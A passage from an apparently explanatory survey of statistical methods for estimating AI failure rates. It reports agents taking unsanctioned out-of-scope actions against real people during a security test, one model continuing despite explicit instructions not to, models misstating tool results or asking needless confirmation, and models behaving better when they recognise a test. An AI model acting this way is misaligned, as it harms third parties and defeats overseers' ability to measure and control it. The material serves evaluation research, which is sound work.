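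Other certificates cover whole conversations. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, define a random procedure for choosing a series of related questions that lead towards a dangerous request. They draw 50 conversations from it, have GPT-4o judge whether any reply gives dangerous help, and calculate a 95% confidence interval for the rate. If none of the 50 is harmful, the interval runs from 0 to 7.1%. This upper limit is slightly higher than the 6% from the rule of three because a two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. The certificate applies to conversations that the procedure would generate, as judged by GPT-4o. An attacker who chooses questions in another way may succeed far more often. Each interval also has up to a 5% chance of missing the true rate, so if a study covers 68 dangerous requests, up to three or four of its intervals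 for any one procedure would be expected to miss.

In *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) try to cover attackers who choose each message after reading the last reply. Suppose that from any safe point in the conversation, and for any message the attacker is allowed to send, the model's probability of staying safe at the next turn is at least p. The probability that it stays safe for k turns is then at least p^k. If p is 95%, this lower bound is about 60% over ten turns and 8% over fifty.

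The paper offers β^k as a better limit, where β is the probability that the model stays safe and also keeps a certain distance from unsafe replies. This is not an improvement, because β would have to be higher than p. It cannot be, since staying safe at a distance is harder than just staying safe, and both probabilities refer to the worst case over the same conversations and messages.

The number of samples also limits the guarantee. The experiments used 100 samples for each group of similar conversations. Even if all 100 are safe, the rule of three supports a value of only 97% for p, which guarantees a 54% chance of staying safe over twenty turns. The formal guarantee also applies only to attackers who change a few characters of a given message, with a limit of five in the main experiments. It covers misspellings and small insertions, but not rewording of the same request. The experiments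 also included attacks that work through meaning and escalate over several turns. The models stayed safe more often than the calculated limit, but this doesn't guarantee safety against other attacks of this kind.

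## From test results to rates in deployment

A thousand test runs without a failure put a 95% upper limit of 0.3% on an agent's failure rate. A service that handles a million tasks could stay within that limit and still fail 3,000 times. With far more runs than the test, the service will meet inputs too rare to have appeared in it. Its users also bring different situations from the ones the testers wrote, so even common failures may occur at a different rate. Researchers have tried to estimate the rate of rare failures by extrapolating from the riskiest test inputs, and to make tests more like real use by running new models on real conversations.

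### Extrapolating from the riskiest inputs

Two prompts may both get harmless answers in a test, even if one would produce a harmful answer once in a thousand tries and the other once in a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a specified unwanted behaviour. They sample many answers to the same prompt and count the bad ones. If the behaviour is a particular sentence, they can calculate its probability directly from the model.

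A few prompts often account for most of the risk, so the forecast concerns the highest elicitation probabilities. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one prompt in n exceeds. With 1,000 test prompts, the highest probability is an estimate of Q(1,000) and the tenth highest is an estimate of Q(100). The aim is to estimate Q(n) for n much larger than 1,000.

The method relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For a wide range of distributions, the maximum of many draws approximately follows one of three standard curves. Jones and colleagues assume that one of these, the Gumbel curve, applies to a score that rises with the elicitation probability p:

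ψ = −ln(−ln p)

For a Gumbel curve with location μ and scale β, the chance that a score exceeds ψ is:

S(ψ) = 1 − e^(−e^(−(ψ − μ)/β)) ≈ e^(−(ψ − μ)/β)

The approximation holds for high scores, because 1 − e^(−ε) is close to ε when ε is small. Taking logarithms gives a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, with a = −1/β and b = μ/β

The analyst fits a and b to the ten highest test scores by least squares, then sets S to 1/n and solves for the score that one prompt in n exceeds:

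ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

Converting the score back into a probability gives −ln Q(n) = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a). Because a is negative, the right-hand side shrinks as n grows. Every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of the probability by the same factor.

Suppose the tenth highest of 1,000 test prompts has an elicitation probability of one in a million, the highest has one in 10,000, and the points between them lie on the line. The base-10 logarithm has gone from −6 to −4, so the factor is two-thirds:

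| Number of prompts | Level that one prompt in that number exceeds |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

A developer who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 test prompts would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong. But a million similar prompts would probably include one that produces the behaviour about once in 15 tries.

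### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude models from 2024. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with results from up to 1,000 times as many. Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when they used 900 prompts to forecast the result for 90,000. The average error was still a factor of about 50, because some of the misses were very large. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, had an average error of a factor of about 250.

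The bell curve also made more of the errors that matter for safety, underestimating the highest probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test with sampled answers, the method predicted whether any of the prompts would succeed more than half the time, and it was right three times out of four.

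Another test was closer to how agents behave. The researchers wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as to act as a sales or medical assistant, and asked the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Where no instructions in the test set had made the model favour the bad option, the forecast of the highest probability was wrong by 14 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for the bell curve's forecast. The improvement is small, and a model's answer to such a question may differ from what it would do.

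For an agent with tools, the time that testing takes is a further obstacle. Nobody can calculate the probability of a harmful run directly, so testers would have to estimate it by repeating each task. Running a thousand tasks a hundred times each would take almost two years of agent time at ten minutes per run, and most elicitation probabilities well below 1% would still be estimated as zero. Jones and colleagues suggest stopping early on tasks that are unlikely to reach the top ten, or using importance sampling to measure the small probabilities.

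### When the forecast is too low

In *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) identified two sources of error in the forecast. The first is fitting a line to a handful of ranked scores. With ten scores, this makes the forecast too high on average for almost any realistic deployment size, which fits the finding that underestimates were in the minority. The second is the shape of the tail. If very high scores thin out faster than the line assumes, the forecast is higher still, and if they thin out more slowly, the two errors partly cancel.

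The dangerous case is a rare type of input that the test set misses. Suppose one task in 10,000 involves an unusual file system on which the agent nearly always deletes something. A test of 1,000 tasks has a 90% chance of including no such task, but a deployment of a million will include about a hundred. If the test misses them, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary tasks, and the line through those scores gives no information about the unusual ones.

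The straight line is also an assumption to check for each behaviour. Schwarzer and Niekum examined several scores, including answer length and toxicity, on a large public set of conversations and found that the tails differed greatly in shape between scores and between sample sizes. A good forecast for one behaviour is therefore little evidence that the method will work for another.

The researchers' remedy is to train the model so that its failures become easier to forecast. At first the models often became predictable by getting worse on many inputs, so the researchers blocked any change that would raise the risk on a task. They then trained a small language model to keep a password secret from users, some of whom used rare and unusually effective attacks. The squared error of the forecast fell about sixtyfold. The worst leak probability fell as far as it did under ordinary safety training,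 and the model's general behaviour changed much less. However, the researchers had planted the rare attacks and included them in the training data, whereas a developer can't train on a kind of failure that nobody has found.

All these forecasts also assume that the test prompts come from the same source as the real ones. If attackers adapt to the model, or customers find new uses for it, the forecasts apply to the wrong population of prompts.

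### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, deal with the difference between test and deployment situations by taking their test inputs from actual use. They start with a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the unreleased model write the next response. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, and a grading model counts the known kinds. The resulting rates are the forecast. After release, the researchers check it by applying the same graders to real traffic.

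They did this for four releases in the GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026, using about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Three of the four releases had a predecessor in the series, which gave 60 forecasts. The correlation between predicted and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. It is high partly because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, so a forecast of no change would also correlate well.

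Predicting the direction of change is a harder test. Of the 13 kinds of prohibited content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12. OpenAI's standard set of difficult prompts, chosen because they had caused trouble before, predicted it correctly for 7. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right for 20 of 27 kinds and the difficult prompts for 16.

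For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its forecasts before looking at the observed rates, although it had revised the method after the release. The table shows some of the best and worst results, per 100,000 responses:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
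| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Pretending to search while using the browser as a calculator | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The simulation predicted the tripling of false statements about tools almost exactly. It also predicted that the calculator trick would become much rarer, but the rate it predicted was too low by a factor of 21. Overall, its forecasts were no better than assuming every rate would stay at its GPT-5.2 level. They were closer than that assumption for 11 of the 20 behaviours, and for 8 of the 11 whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. The method is therefore most useful for spotting large changes, and a developer who needs the rate itself should also look at the previous model's record.

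To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. A faithful simulation would have reproduced the observed rates, but this one did not for the worst forecasts, so those errors came mainly from the simulated environment rather than from using conversations with an older model. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the cause was a difference between their software and the live service, which they have since fixed.

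The audit would have found the calculator trick before users encountered it in GPT-5.1. That is encouraging, but the trick is a single, fairly common behaviour that the researchers already knew about. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million conversations.

### Agents with tools

An agent's next step depends on files, websites and other systems that may have changed since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the results of the agent's tool calls, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff.

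The simulated results were unconvincing at first. A judge model shown a real and a simulated continuation side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. This raised the share to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Simulating GPT-5.4 on its own sessions also gave rates of misbehaviour close to the real ones.

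This shows that the simulation can reproduce a known agent's behaviour, which is a weaker result than forecasting a new agent's. The team made forecasts for GPT-5.5 but did not report observed rates to check them against. The original session is also less useful when the new agent takes a different route, as a more capable agent is likely to do. As with prepared milestones, the new agent may also reach situations that no simulation starts from.

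### Public conversations

Only developers have recent records of their own users' conversations. To see whether outsiders could use the method, Williams and colleagues repeated it with WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. They had three GPT-5 models each rewrite the last response in 100,000 conversations. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave more in 64% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

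Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. Graders normally use that reasoning to judge some kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user. For these, withholding it from the graders raised the average error from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference small enough to be due to chance. An outside auditor could therefore make rough estimates for a chatbot. But WildChat contains few conversations that resemble an agent's work, and the researchers did not test whether it would predict the behaviour of other companies' models equally well.

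### Counting the incident of July 2026

A July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, shows how much a rate depends on test conditions. AISI gave agents a difficult computer-security challenge on a simulated network, running it 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. AISI found no resulting harm.

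The overall rate of 8.2% does not describe any of the seven models. Of the ten runs, one was among the 35 made by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and nine were among the 43 made by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms the count of 43. The other five models took no such action in 44 runs combined, which by the rule of three is compatible with a rate of up to about 7%.

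For Mythos 5, nine runs out of 43 is 21%. The usual exact 95% interval runs from the rate at which nine or more such runs would have a 2.5% probability to the rate at which nine or fewer would:

P(X ≥ 9) = 0.025 at p = 10%

P(X ≤ 9) = 0.025 at p = 36%

The formula behind the interval of 10% to 36% assumes that the 43 runs were independent, but they were not. AISI counted 19 separate actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, and reports that they clustered into a few connected behaviours, mainly a single sustained effort by one agent. Some agents also found and used what earlier agents had left on the public internet. If the 43 runs contained only as much information as 15 independent ones, a rate of 20% would have an interval of 4% to 48%.

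The reuse also makes the 21% depend partly on how many agents AISI ran at about the same time. An agent that finds an earlier agent's work has a route it might not have found or taken alone, so agents tested in isolation might have had a lower rate.

Even a perfect interval would apply only to this test. AISI gave the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous computer-security work. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge appear unsolvable within the rules, though agents also broke the rules in runs without this mistake. Multiplying 21% by the number of times customers use Mythos 5 would therefore give a meaningless figure. AISI declines to estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

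The choice of denominator can change a rate far more than sampling error does. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models got into real outside systems during tests. The company found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, a rate of one in 47,000. It later searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found four cases in all, with no others as severe. That is a rate of one in 120 million, but many of the added transcripts came from situations in which the agent had little opportunity to get into an outside system. A useful rate would count only the runs in which the agent had that opportunity.

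### Replays from a saved point

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, published by AISI in October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the most serious run shortly before its key event. They gave Mythos 5 the summary of its earlier work from that point and let it continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools. They also edited the summary to add evidence that the person affected was real and had nothing to do with the test. Mythos 5 went ahead in every replay, even with 16 such additions. When they also added an explicit instruction not to, it still went ahead in 3 of 25 replays (95% interval 2.5% to 31%).

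These are conditional probabilities. The chance that a new run takes the same action is:

P(action) = P(reaching the saved point) × P(action | saved point) + P(action by another route)

The replays estimate only the second factor. If it is close to 100%, the overall rate depends almost entirely on how often an agent gets to that point, which replays from a single run can't show. Multilevel splitting also restarts runs from saved states, but it first estimates the chance of reaching each stage. The replays do provide evidence about causes, because the researchers could change one piece of information and hold the rest fixed.

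The replays also cast doubt on questionnaires as a measure of risk. When Mythos 5 was given enough added evidence and asked separately, it usually answered that going ahead would harm a real person, but it went ahead just as often. Several other models showed a similar gap between answers and actions, so the multiple-choice method of Jones and colleagues could badly underestimate the harm an agent will do in the middle of a task.

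To see how widespread the behaviour was, the researchers wrote 100 simulated security challenges and ran eight models on them. Each run began with a summary of failed attempts, so these rates are also conditional, here on the agent already being stuck.

| Model | Runs that reached the final stage of an out-of-scope attack | Main reason given for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
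| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros are not equally reliable. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it was blocked, so its rate could be higher where there are fewer obstacles.

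### Models that recognise a test

The fall from 60% for Mythos 5 to almost nothing for later Claude models may not mean the later models are safer. The possibility of being in an alignment test (a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend) appeared in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of runs, but much more often in the reasoning of the later models. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the fall came from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests.

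A simple formula shows the size of the problem. If a model recognises a share r of its tests, and misbehaves at rate f₁ when it does and f₀ when it doesn't, testers will measure:

measured rate = r × f₁ + (1 − r) × f₀

Suppose two models each misbehave in 10% of the runs they take to be real, and never when they recognise a test. If the first recognises 2% of tests and the second recognises 90%, testers will measure misbehaviour rates of 9.8% for the first and 1% for the second. The second model looks about ten times safer, but both would misbehave in 10% of runs in deployment if neither suspected a test there.

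Recognition can also push the rate up. A model that believes nothing around it is real may do things that it would avoid if it thought people could get hurt. When Anthropic replayed one of its own incidents using Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, they acted harmfully less often than Mythos 5, and only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so the result may overstate the danger in real use. But Mythos 5 had described real people as simulated during AISI's test, and a model could make the same mistake while working for a customer. Testers therefore can't assume that recognition always biases the rate in the same direction, or dismiss harmful behaviour because the model said its surroundings were simulated.

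Discarding the runs in which a model mentions a test can miss runs in which it recognised the test without saying so. Mythos 5 raised the idea of an alignment test unprompted in 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what a run had been for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. Some of those answers may have been guesses prompted by the question. The runs that remain after this filtering may also be unrepresentative, since they will tend to come from the scenarios that look least like traps.

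The same bias enters every rate that a developer measures before release, including hazard rates, transition probabilities and elicitation probabilities. More runs do not reduce it, and importance weights do not correct for it. It also makes a clean record weaker evidence of safety. If an agent completes 300 runs without a failure, but behaves well in 270 of them because it recognises them as tests, only the other 30 are informative. The upper limit on the failure rate is then 10% instead of 1%.

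Tests built from real conversations are considerably harder for a model to recognise as tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own work came from a test. It classified as tests at least 98.9% of the records from each group of conventional tests, 5.4% of those from real use and 5.1% of those from simulated deployment. For agents, however, simulated tools can reveal the test even if the task looks real. In AISI's 100 scenarios, GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated.

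## How errors spread through a team of agents

A failure rate measured on one agent may not hold for a team, because a mistake by one agent enters the work of every agent that reads its output. In a typical team, one agent plans a job, others write the code and another reviews it. If the planner names the wrong version of a software package, the rest of the team may build everything on that version.

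Researchers model the spread of errors through a team much as epidemiologists model the spread of disease. They draw the team as a directed graph, with a point for each agent and an arrow from agent j to agent i if j's output enters i's context (the text a model reads before it responds). The adjacency matrix A records the arrows. Its entry aᵢⱼ is 1 if agent i reads agent j's output and 0 otherwise.

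### The spread of one false claim

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, follow a single false claim through a team. An agent has adopted the claim if its output states it or relies on it, but not if it mentions the claim only to reject it. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i has adopted the claim at round t. Two numbers control how this probability changes:

- The adoption probability β is the chance that an agent holding the claim passes it to a given reader in one round.
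- The recovery rate δ is the chance that an agent holding the claim drops it in one round, whether through its own checks or outside evidence.

A reader avoids the claim only if every agent it reads fails to pass it on. If these attempts are independent, we can multiply the probabilities of failure:

sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − Π(1 − βsⱼ(t))]

The product runs over all agents j that agent i reads. The first term covers an agent that already holds the claim and keeps it, and the second covers one that newly adopts it.

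While the claim is still rare, products of two small probabilities are negligible, and the equation becomes linear:

s(t + 1) ≈ [(1 − δ)I + βA]s(t)

In the long run, repeated multiplication by a matrix makes the result grow or shrink by a factor equal to the matrix's largest eigenvalue. The largest absolute eigenvalue of A is its spectral radius, ρ(A), which reflects how strongly the network feeds a signal back into itself. The growth factor is therefore 1 − δ + βρ(A), and the claim spreads if:

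βρ(A) > δ

### Five connected agents and a one-way chain

If five agents all read one another, each reads four others and the spectral radius is 4. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of picking up the claim from any one colleague in a round, and a 30% chance of dropping it. The growth factor is 1 − 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.1, so the claim spreads by about 10% per round at first. In the full equation, it levels off when each agent has about a 22% chance of holding it. If the same agents form a star, in which one coordinator exchanges messages with four workers, the spectral radius is 2 and the growth factor is 0.9, so the claim fades.

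In a one-way chain, each agent reads only the output of the agent before it. Nothing returns to an earlier agent, so the spectral radius is zero and the condition fails for every β. But an error can still travel the whole length of the chain. If each agent has a 92% chance of passing it on, the error gets through all four links 72% of the time.

The condition identifies errors that sustain themselves. An error in a chain eventually dies out once the agents recover, but the last agent may have delivered its report long before then. At a recovery rate of 0.5% per round, the first agent has only about a 50% chance of having dropped the claim after 138 rounds.

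### Measured spread

Xie and colleagues fitted β and δ to teams of five agents that exchanged messages for five rounds, with 20 trials for each network. They planted a random codeword and counted an agent as having adopted it once it appeared in that agent's output.

| Network | β | δ | βρ(A) | Agents reached by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.67 | 0 | 1.34 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92% |
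| Chain with some links back | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0 to 1.5 | 82% |
| All agents read one another | 0.37 | 0.025 | 1.48 | 98% |

The fourth column gives β times each network's spectral radius. For the third network, the radius depends on the randomly drawn backward links. The one-way chain does not meet the condition, but the codeword still reached almost as many agents in the chain as in the fully connected team.

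Agents cannot check whether a meaningless codeword is true, so the near-zero recovery rates show only that agents keep repeating text, not that they fail to correct false claims. The close fit is also weak evidence for the equation, since each pair of parameters had to match only four averages. Xie and colleagues call their indicator a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

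They also ran a more realistic test on six software frameworks for building agent teams, where each team included a reviewer. They put an outdated notice about a data source into one agent's standing instructions. By the end, every agent had adopted the notice in five frameworks, and 89% had in the sixth. Models tend to follow their standing instructions, so an ordinary mistake might spread less reliably.

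Where the error starts can matter as much as the shape of the network. In the two star-shaped frameworks, the adoption rate was 100% when the notice started with the coordinator but only 10% and 16% when it started with a worker, although the spectral radius is the same in both cases. For a star of four agents, the linear equation predicts that a coordinator's error will have about 1.7 times the effect of a worker's, but the measured ratios were about 10 and 6. The coordinators probably filtered out much of what the workers sent, which a model with the same β for every link cannot represent.

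### More links

The spread model describes how an existing error spreads, but agents also make new ones. In *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Parks and Alharthi (2026) had a small Qwen model update a record twelve times, with 100 trials for each of three networks. In the chain, one agent made each update. In the star, four agents proposed an update and a judge combined their proposals. In the mesh, four agents criticised one another's proposals and then voted.

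The chain was the most stable of the three by spectral radius, but it accumulated about 1.7 times as much error as the star or the mesh. A chain passes on each agent's new error in full, whereas averaging four independent errors halves their typical size. The star and the mesh also used at least four times as many model calls per step, so part of their advantage may come from the extra calls. Averaging did not protect against an error in the input. When the researchers altered a starting value, the star's final result changed almost twice as much as the chain's.

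Links can therefore help a team to compare answers as well as spread mistakes. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, calculate when a network can have enough links for accuracy without having too many for safety. If every agent has k links, the average number of further agents that one mistaken agent misleads is:

R = qτk

Here τ is the average number of times a mistaken agent exposes each reader to the claim, and q is the chance that an exposed agent adopts it. An error dies out if R is below 1.

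In their example, 32 agents are each right 65% of the time. An agent that takes a majority vote of its own answer and its colleagues' needs 16 links to be right 90% of the time. If τ is 0.12 and q is one third, R is 0.04k, so any number of links from 16 to 24 gives that accuracy and keeps R below 1. If q is two thirds, R is 1.28 at 16 links, so no network meets both requirements. If each sender instead has a fixed amount of communication to divide among its readers, each new link weakens the others, and R stays the same however many links there are.

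Niu and colleagues then planted a false claim in one of six copies of the model grok-4.3 and ran 36 invented tasks. The first agent misled a third of the agents it was linked to, an average of 0.67, 1.33 and 1.67 others in networks with two, four and five links per agent. An average (R) above 1 should start a growing cascade, but in the twelve tasks that the researchers followed to the end, the claim spread to only a third of the other agents in both of the denser networks. This would happen if all the copies accepted the claim on the same third of the tasks and rejected it on the rest, so that repeated exposure made no difference.

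### Three ways to estimate inherited risk

Three models from the second half of 2026 estimate how agents' errors affect one another. HalluProp (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Before Agents Speak*) estimates this before the agents exchange any messages. IE-Prop (Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026, *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*) examines finished runs. REPA (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *From Local Errors to System Failures*) predicts how strongly a planted error will change a team's final output.

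| Model | Task | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalluProp | Find the agents that will give wrong answers | The same model without spread between agents | AUROC of 84.8%, against 66.9% |
| IE-Prop | Find the finished runs in which the last agent is wrong | A model that ignores incoming messages | AUROC about 5 points higher |
| REPA | Rank conditions by how much an error changes the output | Regression from the planted error straight to the output | Rank correlation of 0.84, against 0.47 |

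AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing gives 50%. The three tasks are too different for these results to show which model is best.

HalluProp combines risks with a formula called noisy-OR, a version of the OR gate in a fault tree. Let πᵢ be agent i's own risk of error and tⱼᵢ the chance that an error passes from agent j to agent i. Then agent i's total risk is:

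hᵢ = 1 − (1 − πᵢ) × Π(1 − tⱼᵢhⱼ)

Suppose an agent has a 10% risk of its own (π) and reads the output of two agents with risks of 20% and 30%, each of which passes on half its errors (t = 0.5). Its total risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.85, or 31%. HalluProp learns π and t from the agents' role descriptions, the question and the network, and repeats the calculation a few times to account for risk passed along several links.

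If the network has loops, this repetition counts some errors twice. Suppose two agents read each other's output, each has a 10% risk of its own, and each passes on half its errors. The true risk for each is 14.5%, but the formula settles at 18% because it counts part of each agent's own risk again when that risk comes back through the other agent.

Lin and colleagues also tested whether the scores were useful. Rewriting the riskiest agent's role to make it more cautious gave teams an average accuracy of 67.6%, and cutting off its outgoing messages gave 63.6%. GUARDIAN, a method that analyses the conversation afterwards, reached 63.5%. But the researchers had deliberately given some agents vague or misleading roles, so the rewriting partly repaired faults they had introduced.

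Under noisy-OR, a less reliable sender can only raise the receiver's risk. In practice, an agent may notice a colleague's mistake and correct it. IE-Prop allows for this by giving each message two possible effects on the log-odds of an error, c if the sender is correct and w if the sender is wrong. With rₚ as the risk that sender p is wrong and b as the evidence from the receiver alone, the receiver's risk r is:

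ln(r/(1 − r)) = b + Σ[(1 − rₚ)c + rₚw]

Suppose the receiver's own evidence gives a risk of 27% (b = −1), the sender is 80% likely to be wrong, and c is −1. If the receiver's reply suggests that it copied the sender, w might be 2, and the risk rises to 60%. If the reply suggests a correction, w might be −1, and the risk falls to 12%, whereas noisy-OR could never give a figure below 27%.

Ganguly and colleagues tested IE-Prop on four-agent teams of small Qwen3 models that answered mathematical, medical and general questions. The average gain was 5 points, but it was only about 2 points when the agents worked in sequence. In those teams, carrying risk forward from earlier agents added 2.4 points compared with using only the immediate sender's local risk. *PropUQ-MAS* (2026), an earlier method based on noisy-OR, did better than IE-Prop in some settings. On types of question that IE-Prop had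 not seen in training, seven of nine comparisons were inconclusive, and each method won one of the other two.

The values of c and w also may not measure what their definitions suggest. In teams where a final agent summarised the work of specialists, IE-Prop ranked errors better when the researchers swapped the labels for correct and wrong senders. More training fixed this but hardly changed the accuracy of the predictions. IE-Prop can therefore help a company choose which finished runs to check, but it doesn't show which messages caused the errors.

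REPA runs the same task with and without a planted error and uses a language model to score how much each agent's input and output change. It uses these scores to estimate how much of a change in input each agent passes on, then combines the estimates along every path through the workflow. Suppose two research agents report to a summariser that gives their reports equal weight, and every agent passes on 80% of any change. An error given to one research agent changes the final output by 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32 of the error's original size. If both research agents receive it, the change is 0.64.

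When there are several kinds of error, REPA uses matrices instead of these numbers and sums their powers, as in the fundamental matrix of a Markov chain. The sum is finite because REPA treats each call to an agent as a separate node, so its graph has no loops. A graph without loops always has a spectral radius of zero, as the one-way chain does, so REPA can measure cascades that the spectral condition does not detect.

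REPA was much better than direct regression at ranking conditions, but only slightly better at predicting the size of a change. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for direct regression. In another test, it identified the source of a fault 77% of the time, compared with 43% for choosing the agent whose output had changed most. However, the fault was always in the first agent. Yu and colleagues note that their scores measure responses to planted errors, not probabilities of failure, so a company can't use them as inputs to a fault tree.

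Their experiments also show that an error does more harm when the whole team receives it. A factual error in the team's shared input cut accuracy by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, while the same kind of error given to one agent cut it by about 2 to 4 points. Agents can share an error through a common input without communicating.

### What the models assume

Both the spread model and noisy-OR treat every message as an independent chance of adoption. With the fitted β of 0.37, an agent that reads four colleagues who all repeat a claim has an 84% chance of adopting it in one round. If adoption instead depends on whether the agent can check the claim, four messages have no more effect than one, and the chance stays at 37%. An agent might also treat the agreement as confirmation, even if all four colleagues copied the same source, and the chance could then be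 higher than 84%.

The spread model also tracks only one falsehood with a fixed meaning, while a working team keeps making new errors and agents can change a claim as they paraphrase it. It assumes a constant recovery rate, although a claim should become harder to remove once other agents have written code and tests that depend on it. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) lets the strength of each connection vary from round to round, but its basic stability test again uses the spectral radius of a fixed matrix.

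The analyst also has to know which agents read each other's output. Some frameworks choose which agent speaks next based on the conversation so far. Agents also send messages to the wrong colleague, as did the one that renamed itself Alex Turner, and a shared file can link two agents that never exchange a message. Logs of what entered each agent's context give a more accurate graph of these connections than the team's official design, but they cover past runs, and the next job may connect the agents differently.

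### When a reviewer reduces error

In the spread model, a good reviewer lowers β or raises δ. But a reviewer can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Suppose a share e of answers are wrong before review, and the reviewer repairs a share d of those and spoils a share f of the right ones. Then:

error rate after review = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

A reviewer that corrects half the wrong answers and spoils 10% of the right ones cuts a 40% error rate to 26%. If only 10% of answers were wrong to begin with, the same reviewer raises the error rate to 14%. As agents become more accurate, a reviewer has to spoil a smaller share of the right answers to reduce errors overall.

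The choice of reviewer makes a large difference. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a mid-range reviewer from a different family of models raised accuracy by 12 percentage points without spoiling any correct answers. A model that reviewed its own work rejected 35% of its correct answers and brought no significant gain. The weakest reviewer changed none of the 100 final answers but doubled token use. Even a different model may share the mistakes of the model it reviews. According to a study cited in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), when two models both erred on one set of tests, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

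Reviewers are more useful when they can produce evidence. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes critics that run their own tests. One agent had tested its search pattern and declared the job finished. The critic then tried a line with the date before the network address and found that the pattern missed it, which gave the agent a specific failure to fix. Using four critics instead of one raised average accuracy by 3.1 points and total cost by a third.

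An error can still spread after an agent finds it if the team carries on with the old answer. *Precise but Uncoupled* (2026) compared a dedicated reviewer with an open discussion among agents. The reviewer's warnings pointed to real errors 86% of the time, compared with 64% for those in the discussion, but they led to fewer repairs because they were less likely to change the answer the team took forward.

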